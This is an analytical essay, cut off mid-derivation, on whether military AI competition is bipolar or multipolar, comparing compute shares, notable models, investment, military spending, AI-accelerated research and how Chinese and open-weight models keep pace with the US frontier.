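# Bipolar or Multipolar: The Structure of Military AI Competition among Major and Smaller States

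## What bipolar and multipolar mean when applied to military AI

Military AI is the use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, for jobs that range from sorting satellite images to guiding a drone onto its target. The United States and China lead the world in AI by most measures, and many accounts treat military AI as a contest between them. Other accounts include more countries. Russia, Israel, Ukraine, South Korea and several European countries also build military AI, and for a small state it can be a cheap way to hurt a much stronger opponent. The disagreement bears on which governments would have to sign an arms control agreement for it to work, and on whether two governments could keep the technology from everyone else.

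Political scientists describe such structures by their polarity, the number of "poles" in a system. A pole is a state, or a bloc acting as one, with enough capability and independence that every other major actor must plan around it. A bipolar system has two poles, as during the Cold War between the United States and the Soviet Union. A multipolar system has three or more, as in Europe before 1914. A unipolar system has one, which is how the 1990s are usually described. Scholars have long disagreed about which is most likely to lead to war.

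### Why capability alone does not make a pole

The definition explicitly requires independence. The words "every other major actor" also make reach a requirement, since a state whose forces matter only to its neighbours does not qualify. Both requirements are familiar from the study of great powers, an older term for roughly the same thing. Lind (2024), in *Back to Bipolarity*, collects the standard definitions. Jack Levy looks for strong armed forces and "relative self-sufficiency" in security. Nuno Monteiro sets a stricter test, under which a state must be able to sustain political and military operations, unaided, in at least one important region beyond its own, at a level close to that of the strongest state. John Mearsheimer requires only that the state could put up a serious fight against the strongest one in an all-out conventional war. None of these definitions requires a state to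 equal the strongest one. At its peak the Soviet Union had about 44 percent of American GDP, by Lind's figures, yet the United States still devoted much of its military and diplomatic effort to it for decades.

Independence matters in AI because a state can hold a critical capability without fully controlling who gets access to it. The Dutch company ASML makes almost all of the lithography machines that print circuits onto advanced chips. This gives the Netherlands a chokepoint, a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that they can deny others access. But the machines contain essential American parts. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), a policy analysis from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), recounts how Washington used that fact to press the Dutch government into withholding export licences for China.

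Ukraine lacks the reach to count as a pole. Its army fights with its own AI-guided drones, and in April 2026, according to Späth, it became the first to take an enemy position using only unmanned machines. Russia has to plan around these capabilities. The United States and China can learn from them, but neither has to arrange its forces to meet a Ukrainian threat.

Independence can also disappear in a crisis. Simms (2026), in *There Are Only Four Great Powers*, distinguishes peacetime GDP from wartime GDP, because sanctions or a blockade can cut a country off from the markets, credit and raw materials behind its wealth. The same reasoning applies to compute, the computing capacity (mainly specialised chips in data centres) used to train and run AI models. A military that rents compute from a foreign cloud company can use it only as long as the company and its home government allow.

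The number of poles depends on the test used. Lind finds two great powers, the United States and China. Simms, who judges states by their resources, reach, reputation and resilience, adds Russia and Britain, with France as a doubtful fifth. Britain's inclusion is hard to reconcile with a definition based on independence, because Simms grants that France's nuclear arsenal is more independent than Britain's. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in 2023 that the world was neither bipolar nor multipolar, since the United States stood safely above China and far above everyone else; *The End of the American Era*, a reply to them, disputes this. The European Union has the wealth of a pole but is usually left out. The scholar Øystein Tunsjø, whose case for bipolarity is summarised in The National Interest's *America Is Navigating a Bipolar Era Amid a Growing Chinese Threat*, excludes it because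 it does not act as a single unit on most matters of high politics.

### Three layers of military AI

These counts all concern power in general. Military AI needs to be divided more finely because it has three layers, and a country can be strong in one and weak in another.

General models are the large systems behind chatbots, which armed forces adapt to their own work. The US military used one of them, Claude, from the American company Anthropic, to help prepare its opening strikes on Iran in February 2026. A second layer is analysis and command software, which combines sensor data, flags possible targets and helps staff plan. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System is the best-known example. Späth reports that it helped planners select more than 1,000 Iranian targets within 24 hours, and that in tests a cell of 20 people using it matched the speed of a 2,000-person cell from the 2003 invasion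 of Iraq. These figures don't measure how many of the targets were correctly chosen. The third layer is autonomous weapons. Some Ukrainian drones, for example, carry a camera and a processor that keep tracking a target after jamming has cut the link to the pilot.

One layer can depend on another. Claude ran inside Maven during the Iran campaign, so a country that wants the same planning software must also build or obtain a general model.

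The number of makers grows from one layer to the next. Späth counts only a handful of general models at the top of the benchmarks, all from American or Chinese companies except one from the French firm Mistral. Analysis and command software has more makers. Israel built its own systems, the Gospel and Lavender, to flag buildings and people for attack. Ukraine uses AI software to search satellite images for Russian positions, though it also relies on Gotham, a product of the American company Palantir. Autonomous weapons have far more makers, and more than 200 Ukrainian companies alone help produce AI-powered drones. A count of companies is weak evidence of military effect, but it shows how low the barrier to entry has become. Much of the argument about polarity therefore depends on which layer decides wars, because far more states can compete in cheap drones than in the best general models.

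### The debate since 2018

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) described AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the combustion engine, that goes into many weapons but is not itself a weapon. Horowitz argued that whether AI would favour a few states or many depended on where the militarily useful advances came from.

In one scenario, the important advances in military AI come from commercial companies. Commercial technology spreads fast because firms sell it and rivals copy it, so an early lead does not last. Competition would then resemble the late nineteenth-century rivalry among many countries in steel and chemicals more than the two-sided space race of the Cold War. Horowitz thought that companies in Brazil, Germany, Japan or Singapore might lead or follow closely behind. In the other scenario, the important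 advances have no civilian counterpart. The main example is software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed. Others could copy such systems only by espionage or slow imitation, so competition would stay among the leading militaries, such as the United States, China and Russia.

Either way, Horowitz argued, much would depend on adoption capacity, a military's financial and organisational ability to turn an available technology into usable force. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but saw its planes mainly as spotters for battleships. The American and Japanese navies used the carrier as a floating airfield, which changed naval warfare.

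Developments since then have combined elements of both scenarios. Commercial companies do drive the technology, but the most advanced AI has not spread as the commercial scenario implied, because training the best models takes enormous amounts of energy, chips and capital. Horowitz had briefly raised this possibility, noting that the cost of computing might price out all but the wealthiest companies and countries. He also pointed out that an algorithm needs far less computing power to run than to train, which helps explain why states that cannot build the best models can still use good ones. But his article covered narrow AI, meaning systems built for a single task, and not general models, which have the fewest makers today.

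In *The end of military-techno Pax Americana*, James Johnson (2019) asked whether rivalry between the United States and China would produce a new bipolar order rather than a multipolar one. In *The US, Indo-Pacific, AI and Emerging Security Technologies*, Johnson (2022) considered bipolarity more likely in the short to medium term. Over a longer period, commercial technology would strengthen advanced small and middle-sized states such as South Korea, Singapore, Australia and New Zealand, giving the contest more multipolar traits. Purely military research would work against this shift, since smaller states would find its results difficult and costly to copy.

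Johnson's use of "multipolar" conflates the spread of capability to more countries with a rise in the number of poles. Singapore could become a pioneer in AI without the major powers having to plan around it. If thirty countries field AI-guided drones, and all of them depend on American or Chinese chips and models, capability has spread widely but the system still has two poles.

### Four claims about the structure

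Four publications from 2026 set out the main positions. They use different measures and time horizons, so some of the positions are compatible.

In *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, Segal states most plainly that the AI world is currently bipolar. In 2024 the United States had 40 notable models, China 15 and Europe three. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of how much work linked AI chips can do together, and China had 15 percent. Segal doubts that middle powers, states with substantial wealth and institutions but not the scale of the two leaders, can build independent AI.

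The model counts fit Segal's claim better than the compute figures. China had five times as many notable models as Europe, and the United States had fewer than three times as many as China. In compute, the larger gap is between the United States and China. The American share was five times China's, and China's was three times the European Union's, which Späth puts at around 5 percent. Judged by compute alone, the system might be called unipolar. Both sets of figures describe civilian industry and are more than a year old. Segal's claim would fail if a third country, or the EU acting as one, came close to China on both measures, or if China slipped back towards the rest.

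Segal notes that both companies and states are competing. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, against about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, likewise sees one race between two superpowers and another among a handful of companies. But governments command armies, which is a reason to count companies towards the states they answer to. Companies and their governments still clash sometimes. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk while US forces were using Claude in operations against Iran.

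Colin Kahl (2026), in the *Foreign Affairs* article *The Myth of the AI Race*, also sees two poles but expects them to lead in different areas. Kahl calls the most plausible outcome an "asymmetric form of AI bipolarity". The United States would keep its lead in advanced AI services because of its models and its roughly 70 percent share of global compute, compared with about 10 percent for Chinese companies. China would spread slightly weaker but cheaper technology around the world and build AI into machines, factories and infrastructure. This forecast would be weakened if one country came to lead in all of these areas, or if a third country took the lead in one. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, had already listed integrating AI into national security organisations and integrating it into the economy as separate races, so a lead in industrial AI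 is not enough to show military strength.

In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House, Bego (2026) accepts that the United States and China are firmly in front. But over time a multipolar and fragmented landscape "may emerge", as four trends in defence investment, ties between states and technology firms, national self-reliance and AI valuations push more countries to develop their own systems. Bego separates the race to build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, from the races to spread AI through the economy and to find uses for it. Smaller countries have better chances in the last two races than in the first.

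A claim that something "may emerge" is compatible with any outcome. A testable version would be that, by a stated date, at least one country or bloc other than the United States and China can equip its forces with AI that neither of them can withhold. The claim would be weakened if new defence money went mostly to American suppliers, or if supposedly sovereign systems ran on American chips and cloud services. Fragmentation needs a separate test, because two camps with incompatible technology would be fragmented but still bipolar. Bego's paper covers the political economy of AI and expressly sets aside battlefield usefulness, so even full confirmation would be stronger evidence of a multipolar market than of multipolar military power.

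Späth, finally, describes two contests. For the United States and China, AI is "first-past-the-post", and the loss from coming second compounds. All other states compete over the terms of their dependence and over how well their institutions turn available AI into military and economic results. Open-weight models make this second contest worth entering. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the models, and Späth cites an estimate that they catch up with the best closed models within three to six months. Part of the reason is distillation, the training of a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one, which the leading American companies are trying to stop. Späth presents this pattern as an observation about the recent past, with no guarantee that it will last. If open models fell permanently behind, or if the tasks that decide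 battles came to require the newest models, states that had built their plans on open models would be left with inadequate ones, and the more hopeful claim, that the second contest is worth entering, would fail.

The two halves are also hard to reconcile. If open models reach the frontier within months, it is hard to see why second place should do China so much harm. And a lead of a few months, if it is decisive between the two leaders, should also put armies that run on open models at a disadvantage. Späth answers that most states want things from AI that do not require frontier models. Another possible answer is that the lead grows because the best models help to build their successors, which Segal raises as a reason middle powers might never catch up. Kahl rejects the idea of a single finishing line even for the United States and China. Kahl and Späth cannot both be right about that contest,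 because second place in frontier models is either a compounding loss or one that strength in manufacturing and cheap models can make up for.

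## How analysts count the powers

Segal's claim that AI is bipolar rests on a count of powers. To make such a count, an analyst picks an indicator such as chips, money or models, works out each state's share of the world total, and applies a rule that turns the shares into a number of poles. Scholars who follow these steps still disagree. *Assumption Testing* (2023), a paper on the dangers of multipolarity from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, mentions three analyses that covered 1919. One classed the world as unipolar, one as multipolar with evenly matched powers, and one as multipolar with a few states clearly ahead.

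### Rules for turning shares into poles

One rule counts a state as a pole if it has at least a fixed fraction of what the strongest state has, but no theory determines the fraction. Soviet GDP peaked at about 44 percent of American GDP, so the Cold War was bipolar under a threshold of 40 percent but unipolar under one of 50 percent. The counts below use 40 percent only because it makes the Cold War bipolar.

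Another rule, as the Stimson Center describes it, is based on states' shares of the world's power resources. A system is unipolar when one state holds half of them, bipolar when two states together do, and multipolar when it takes three or more.

The effective number of powers needs no cut-off. It is

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

where each s is one state's share, written as a fraction. Economists use the same sum of squares to measure how concentrated a market is. If n states have equal shares, each share is 1/n, the squares add up to n × 1/n² = 1/n, and N equals n. Two states with half each therefore give N = 2. Shares of 90 and 10 percent give 1/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.2, because squaring shrinks a small share far more than a large one.

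In Segal's figures for May 2025, the United States has 75 percent of compute and China has 15 percent. The squares of these shares, 0.5625 and 0.0225, add up to 0.585, so N is 1.71. The other 10 percent has little effect, since N would fall only to 1.68 even if a single country held all of it.

N can mislead when it is close to 2. If a leader holds 70 percent and thirty small states hold 1 percent each, N is also 2.0, although there is no second power. N measures only how concentrated the shares are, so analysts have to look at the shares themselves to see whether the leader has a rival.

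### Compute

The research institute Epoch AI published newer estimates in October 2026. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72 percent of the AI compute acquired since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI based the estimates on customs records, a workable method because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. N is now between 1.8 and 1.9, depending on how the other countries divide the remaining 18 percent.

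That is slightly higher than 1.7, but China has not caught up. Its compute was a fifth of the American total in the older data and is a seventh in the newer data. N rose because countries other than the two leaders have a larger share. The increase may not be real, since the older data covered only known supercomputers and the newer data estimate all AI chips. Recent purchases are more concentrated than the existing stock. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the release, gives the American share of compute acquired in the first half of 2026 as 78 percent. With a share that large, N for the newly acquired compute cannot exceed about 1.6.

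China's share also depends on the unit. China has 18 percent of the chips, 何 reports, but only about 10 percent of the computing power because many of those chips are weak. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project on Europe's future in AI, uses Epoch AI's separate data on chip ownership. There China has 11.5 percent measured in gigawatts of electrical power and about 5 percent measured in H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. China's share is higher in gigawatts because its chips use more electricity for the same work.

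The count also depends on how analysts treat America's partners. Europe 2031 puts Europe's current share at about 5 percent. The AI Futures Project, whose projections Europe 2031 starts from, assumes 87 percent for the United States and 11 percent for China in 2026, which leaves 2 percent for everyone else and lowers N to 1.3.

### Models and investment

Stanford University's AI Index counts the "notable" models that each country produces in a year. According to Data Party THU's *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape*, the index lists 50 for 2025 from the United States, 31 from China, five from South Korea and one each from Canada, France and Britain. The United Nations University gives 30 for China. N is about 2.3 with either figure for China, and about 1.8 with the 2024 counts that Segal used.

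By this measure the world became much more bipolar in a year, as China's count of notable models rose from 38 to 62 percent of the American count. But someone has to judge which models are notable, and a minor release counts as much as the best model in the world. Companies also release models at different rates. OpenAI accounted for 19 models in 2025 and Anthropic for seven, which is a poor guide to their relative strength.

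Private investment is far more lopsided. Yurieva, in *Who moves next in the global AI race?*, puts it at $285.9 billion in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. The Chinese figure excludes government guidance funds, the state-backed pools of capital that invest in favoured industries. N would be 1.1 for these two countries alone, but calculating it for the world would require figures for other states. The Boston Consulting Group (BCG, 2026) estimates capital spending by the largest technology companies at more than $400 billion in the United States in 2025 and $63 billion in China, a milder ratio of about 6 to 1.

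### Military spending and output

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) estimates that the world spent $2,887 billion on its armed forces in 2025. The United States accounted for 33 percent, China for 12 percent and Russia for 6.6 percent. Germany had 3.9 percent, India 3.2, Britain 3.1, Ukraine and Saudi Arabia 2.9 each, France 2.4 and Japan 2.2. The shares of the 40 largest spenders give an N of about 7.4.

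N is high because many medium-sized states spend substantial sums, mostly on defence within their own region, not because there are seven great powers. It is also insensitive to whether China counts as a second pole, the question that interests most analysts. SIPRI converts budgets at market exchange rates, which probably understates China's spending, since soldiers and weapons cost less there. Doubling the Chinese figure would move N only from 7.4 to 7.1, but it would raise China from 35 to 70 percent of the American level. Under the 40 percent threshold, that would change the count from one pole to two.

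Accounting conventions also affect the count. SIPRI treats military aid as spending by the donor, and American spending fell by 7.5 percent in 2025 mainly because Washington approved no new money for Ukraine. A cut in aid can therefore make the world look more multipolar even if the donor's own forces are as strong as before.

| Indicator | United States | China | China relative to US | N | States needed to reach half |
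|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI supercomputers, May 2025 | 75% | 15% | 20% | 1.7 | 1 |
| AI compute acquired since 2022 | 72% | 10% | 14% | 1.8–1.9 | 1 |
| Notable models, 2025 | 56% | 35% | 62% | 2.3 | 1 |
| Military spending, 2025 | 33% | 12% | 35% | 7.4 | 3 |

If a pole is any state with at least 40 percent of the leader's total, there are two poles in notable models but only one in compute and one in military spending. If the poles are the largest states that together hold more than half of the world total, compute and notable models have one pole each. Military spending has three, because the United States and China together account for only 45 percent and Russia's share takes the sum past half. Military spending is therefore unipolar under the first rule and multipolar under the second, based on the same SIPRI data.

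The model count measures a civilian product, and the other indicators all measure money or equipment. Military drone production would be a better guide to who can field autonomous weapons, but governments publish no comparable figures. Governments at war have reasons to exaggerate, and a total may combine cheap quadcopters with long-range aircraft without showing how many carry any AI. Industrial robot installations are a rough civilian substitute, since they bear on a country's ability to manufacture in quantity. China installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to BCG. That share puts N between 2.0 and 3.4 and makes China the leader.

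### Whose data centre is it?

Before analysts can assign shares to states, they must decide what belongs to each state. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026), a University of Cambridge study, divides the AI supply chain into 137 positions that a country can occupy. Switzerland is linked to nine of them through companies headquartered there, but to only one through activity on its soil. Vietnam has the reverse pattern, with one position through its own firms and four through activity on its territory. Liu and Turobov stress that neither kind of link is enough to establish government control.

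Compute raises the same problem. In Sines, on the Portuguese coast, Microsoft and Nscale are building a very large AI campus, one of Yurieva's examples of foreign-owned infrastructure in Europe. Analysts would credit its chips to Portugal if they counted by location, to the companies' home countries if they counted by ownership, and to whoever rents the chips if they counted by use. Capital also crosses borders. Private equity and venture capital firms in the EU invested $6.8 billion in local AI companies in 2025 and $6.2 billion in American ones.

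Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips by the company that owns them, wherever they are, so chips that American companies own abroad count as American. It does not track who uses the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies, and Chinese firms can rent some abroad. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Counting that share as American state power assumes that Washington could direct the companies in a crisis.

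Some published rankings are wrong. The data-graphics site Voronoi (2025) placed the United Arab Emirates second in the world, with the equivalent of more than 23 million H100s on about 188,000 chips. That is over 120 H100s per chip, far beyond any existing product. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a worldwide total of just over 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. Voronoi probably counted planned data centres as if they were already running.

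### What national totals leave out

Resources do not automatically become military strength. The CINC score, the most widely used index of national power, includes population and steel production, which suited the mechanised wars of the twentieth century. The Stimson Center points out that Russia, judged by its resources, should have crushed Ukraine in 2022, but poor strategy, poor training and corruption prevented it. Military budgets are also flawed as evidence about AI, because most of the money is spent on other things. The United States, for example, allocated $9.9 billion in 2025 to a single class of nuclear-armed submarine.

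The political scientist Michael Beckley objects to gross totals because they count what a large population produces but not what it costs to maintain. He instead multiplies GDP by GDP per head. SIPRI's spending ratios imply a GDP of about $31 trillion for the United States and $20 trillion for China, a lead of 1.6 to 1. American GDP per head is more than six times as high, so the lead grows to roughly 10 to 1 on Beckley's measure. The measure equals GDP squared divided by population, so if two states have equal economies, the one with half as many people scores twice as high. This is a blunt correction, because a long war also requires people to work in factories and serve in armies.

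Compute also has a kind of upkeep, because much of the American stock is already in use, for example to serve paying cloud customers or, at Google and Meta, to choose which posts and advertisements people see. A net measure would count only the compute that a government could give its armed forces without shutting down services the economy needs. None of the estimates above is a net measure, so it is unclear how much of the seven-to-one American lead over China would carry over into a war.

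Secrecy distorts the totals as well. According to SIPRI, about 79 percent of Russia's national defence budget was classified in 2025. SIPRI has to estimate the figures for both Russia and China, and it leaves out North Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Economists at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat data on Chinese AI clusters as a lower bound because little information is public. Smuggled chips are also hard to count. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, or roughly a third of all Chinese compute.

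If Epoch AI's figure of 10 percent for China left out all of these chips, China would have 50 percent more compute than estimated. That would still be only about a fifth of the American total, below the 40 percent threshold for counting as a pole on compute. Classified military programmes are harder to account for, because nobody outside them knows how much compute or software they use.

### Composite indices and their weights

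No single indicator is complete, so some analysts combine many. BCG compares countries on 19 variables in six groups: capital, talent, intellectual property, data, energy and compute. On most variables, the leading country scores 1 and the others score in proportion, so a country with half as many patents as the leader gets 0.5. BCG then averages the scores within nearly every group.

Averaging the variables within each group gives them weights that the final chart does not show. Intellectual property has six variables and compute has two, so the quality of a country's best models makes up a sixth of the intellectual property score, while formal access to advanced chips makes up half of the compute score.

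BCG's compute scores depend heavily on the measures chosen. They average two variables, data-centre capacity and access to leading chips. The first counts all data centres, whether or not they run AI, and puts the United States at more than 50 gigawatts, China at 31 and the European Union at 12. The second is 1 where no formal barriers apply and 0.75 or 0.5 under export controls. China gets about 0.62 for capacity and between 0.56 and 0.69 for compute overall. The EU gets 0.24 for capacity and, if it faces no formal barriers, 1 for access, which averages 0.62. It would therefore roughly tie with China despite having well under half the capacity. A footnote in the BCG article cites an estimate that the United States has eight times China's AI computing power, which would cut China's capacity score to 0.13. BCG says it used total capacity because comparable figures for AI alone were not public.

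An average also lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another, which some theorists reject. Kenneth Waltz, whom the Stimson Center quotes, held that a state cannot be a great power if the strongest states leave it "vastly outmatched" in any element of power. Whether China passes this test in AI depends on whether having a seventh of American compute counts as being vastly outmatched. Kahl assumes that manufacturing and cheap models can compensate for such a gap, so his asymmetric bipolarity is more consistent with an average than with Waltz's rule.

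BCG's article warns executives that they may soon have to choose between American and Chinese technology, and BCG, a consultancy, sells advice on that choice. Much of the data comes from outside providers, so this interest is no reason to distrust it. But BCG built the comparison to measure the supply of commercial AI, and none of the 19 variables concerns armed forces. *Beyond the Benchmarks*, a report from the American bank JPMorganChase, includes the military and security among its seven dimensions, but it compares only the United States and China, so it cannot show whether a third power exists.

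### No index of military AI

No widely used index measures military AI itself. The available figures are most useful for general models, since compute and notable models help indicate who can build one. They are almost no use for assessing analysis and command software, whose value depends on a military's own data and on whether its staff officers trust the results. Analysts of autonomous weapons have counts of companies and unreliable production totals. A direct measure would need to record which systems are in service, how many units have trained with them and how well they work under jamming, but armed forces keep most of that secret.

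Ukraine's army uses AI-guided drones in combat, but the substitute measures analysts use would not lead anyone to expect this. Ukraine is absent from the list of countries with notable AI models in 2025, and it ranks seventh in military spending, just above Saudi Arabia.

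## How frontier AI becomes concentrated in two countries

Ukraine can field AI-guided drones without a notable general model of its own, but only a few countries can build the best models. A company that builds one gains money and tools for building the next, which makes it harder for others to catch up.

### From capital to capability and back

The process starts when a company raises money and spends it on chips, data centres and power. It uses these to train a model and to run many smaller experiments on how to train it better. Investors expect the spending to pay off because of scaling laws, the observation that performance improves predictably as a model, its training data and its compute grow. Segal notes that many leaders of the top companies believe these laws will keep holding, while other researchers are more sceptical about where they lead.

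The better model then earns revenue, part of which buys more compute. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. Growth accelerated because Anthropic, whose revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, made up more of the total. Todd leaves open whether Anthropic can keep that pace. Competition from open-weight models weakens the link between better models and revenue, because it pushes prices below what the technology is worth to its users.

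The developer with the better model also uses it to write code, run experiments and analyse results when building the next one, so the same staff get through more research. If this effect is strong, the developer's lead can grow even over a rival with just as much money.

This loop runs inside companies and does not itself limit the frontier to two countries. The most successful of these companies are American. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American frontier companies against a changing group of dozens in China. China is the only other country with enough compute, capital and engineers to follow closely. Developers elsewhere have less of all three, and they must also sell models that may be no better than ones their customers can download for free. Free Chinese models therefore spread the use of AI but probably discourage other countries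 from developing their own.

### Does AI speed up AI research?

The best evidence comes from METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models. From August to October 2026, its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They measured the models' progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many tests into one scale. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

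METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's speed-up, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

The size of the speed-up is less certain than its existence. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to more complex work.

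METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders cannot check the redacted evidence, which weakens the public case for the speed-up in AI R&D. The redactions can also help keep frontier AI concentrated, because rivals cannot easily copy secret methods.

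Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI would have to help researchers to double the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The calculation treats capability as a product:

capability = training compute × compute multipliers

Compute multipliers are improvements in method that get more out of the same chips. The growth rates of the two factors add up. Suppose that each once supplied half of all growth and that compute keeps growing as before. To double the total, the multipliers must then grow three times as fast, because 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Finding multipliers takes both researchers and experiments, and in Cotra's simple model the two matter equally:

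rate of discovery = √(research labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays fixed, making two to three times as many discoveries takes four to nine times as much labour. Discoveries also get harder as the easy ones run out, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times as much labour. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve.

By the same formula, a shortage of chips is hard to overcome. The United States has five to seven times as much total compute as China, depending on the data. If compute for experiments follows the same ratio, Chinese developers need five to seven times as much research labour as American developers to make discoveries at the same rate. AI can supply some of that labour, but it can do the same for American developers.

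An estimate of a tenfold gain in labour may be too high. Kwa, another METR researcher, points out that the rest of the work can limit the gain from faster coding. If that work is a strict bottleneck and takes half of the time, even instantaneous coding can only double total output. METR itself found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. But its assessment covers only one American company, so it cannot show whether Chinese developers get similar help from their own models.

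### How followers keep up

Publishing a model's weights is the most direct way to spread capability. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calls it by far the largest of its kind. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2,800 gigabytes, the combined memory of 35 H100 chips. Most defence ministries could afford a cluster that size, but it would be too large for a drone to carry. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent US developers also building products on Chinese open models. But a published model does not give its users the means to train the next one.

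In distillation, a developer that is behind sends a stronger model a very large number of prompts, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This lets it skip much of the trial and error that went into the stronger model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output.

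The US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 is much weaker at cyberattacks than at general tasks. A distilled model learns only from the answers its developer can collect, and the public versions of American models have safeguards against helping with such attacks. The gap is consistent with distillation but does not prove it, since a developer with few chips might also have neglected this skill.

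How much China depends on distillation affects whether it counts as an independent pole in frontier AI. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States. The homegrown part comes from domestic compute, talent and data. The American part comes from distillation, smuggled chips, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models in research. They ask whether China would catch up if American companies slowed down. It would if the homegrown part is large enough, but if China relies mostly on the American part, its progress would slow too.

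Researchers who move take unpublished methods with them. According to Segal's figures, China trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers, but the United States attracts the most talented. Migration therefore adds to the concentration of frontier AI in the United States for now, though that concentration would fall if more of these researchers returned home.

Training methods that use less compute also help followers. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. OpenAI's GPT-5, released almost six months earlier, took about 6.6 × 10²⁵. The Chinese model came within two points of GPT-5 on the ECI with less than a tenth of the training compute. Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 figure speculative, and distillation may account for part of the difference in compute.

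Leaders can adopt cheaper methods too, and they have more chips to use them on. In spring 2026 the US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), found that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. By December that advantage had nearly gone, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), a Chinese analysis. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 points on an index run by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, at an average of $1.01 per task. GLM-5.4, from the Chinese company Zhipu, scored 42 points at $5.08.

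### The lag in months

Evaluators usually express the gap as the time since an American or closed model first reached the follower's score.

| Evaluator | Models compared with the frontier | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
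| UK AI Security Institute | Open-weight, cyber skills only | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

Two measures of how far open-weight models lag the frontier moved in opposite directions. Edwards and Emberson (2026) note in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that the average lag of four months is slightly more than the three months Epoch AI found in October 2025. In cyber skills, the lag shrank from the range of six to ten months that held through most of 2025, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by Britain's AISI. Clark (2026) adds in *Import AI 465* that the lag was somewhat longer on extended attacks than on narrow tasks.

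The measured gap between V4 Pro and American models depends heavily on the choice of tests. On benchmarks that DeepSeek selected and reported itself, V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old. CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance, included two that developers could not have trained on, and found the same model eight months behind. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, the scores were 44 and 78. Developers can tune a model to public tests, so unpublished ones are better evidence.

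CAISI combines its tests with a method that psychologists developed for examinations. The probability that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

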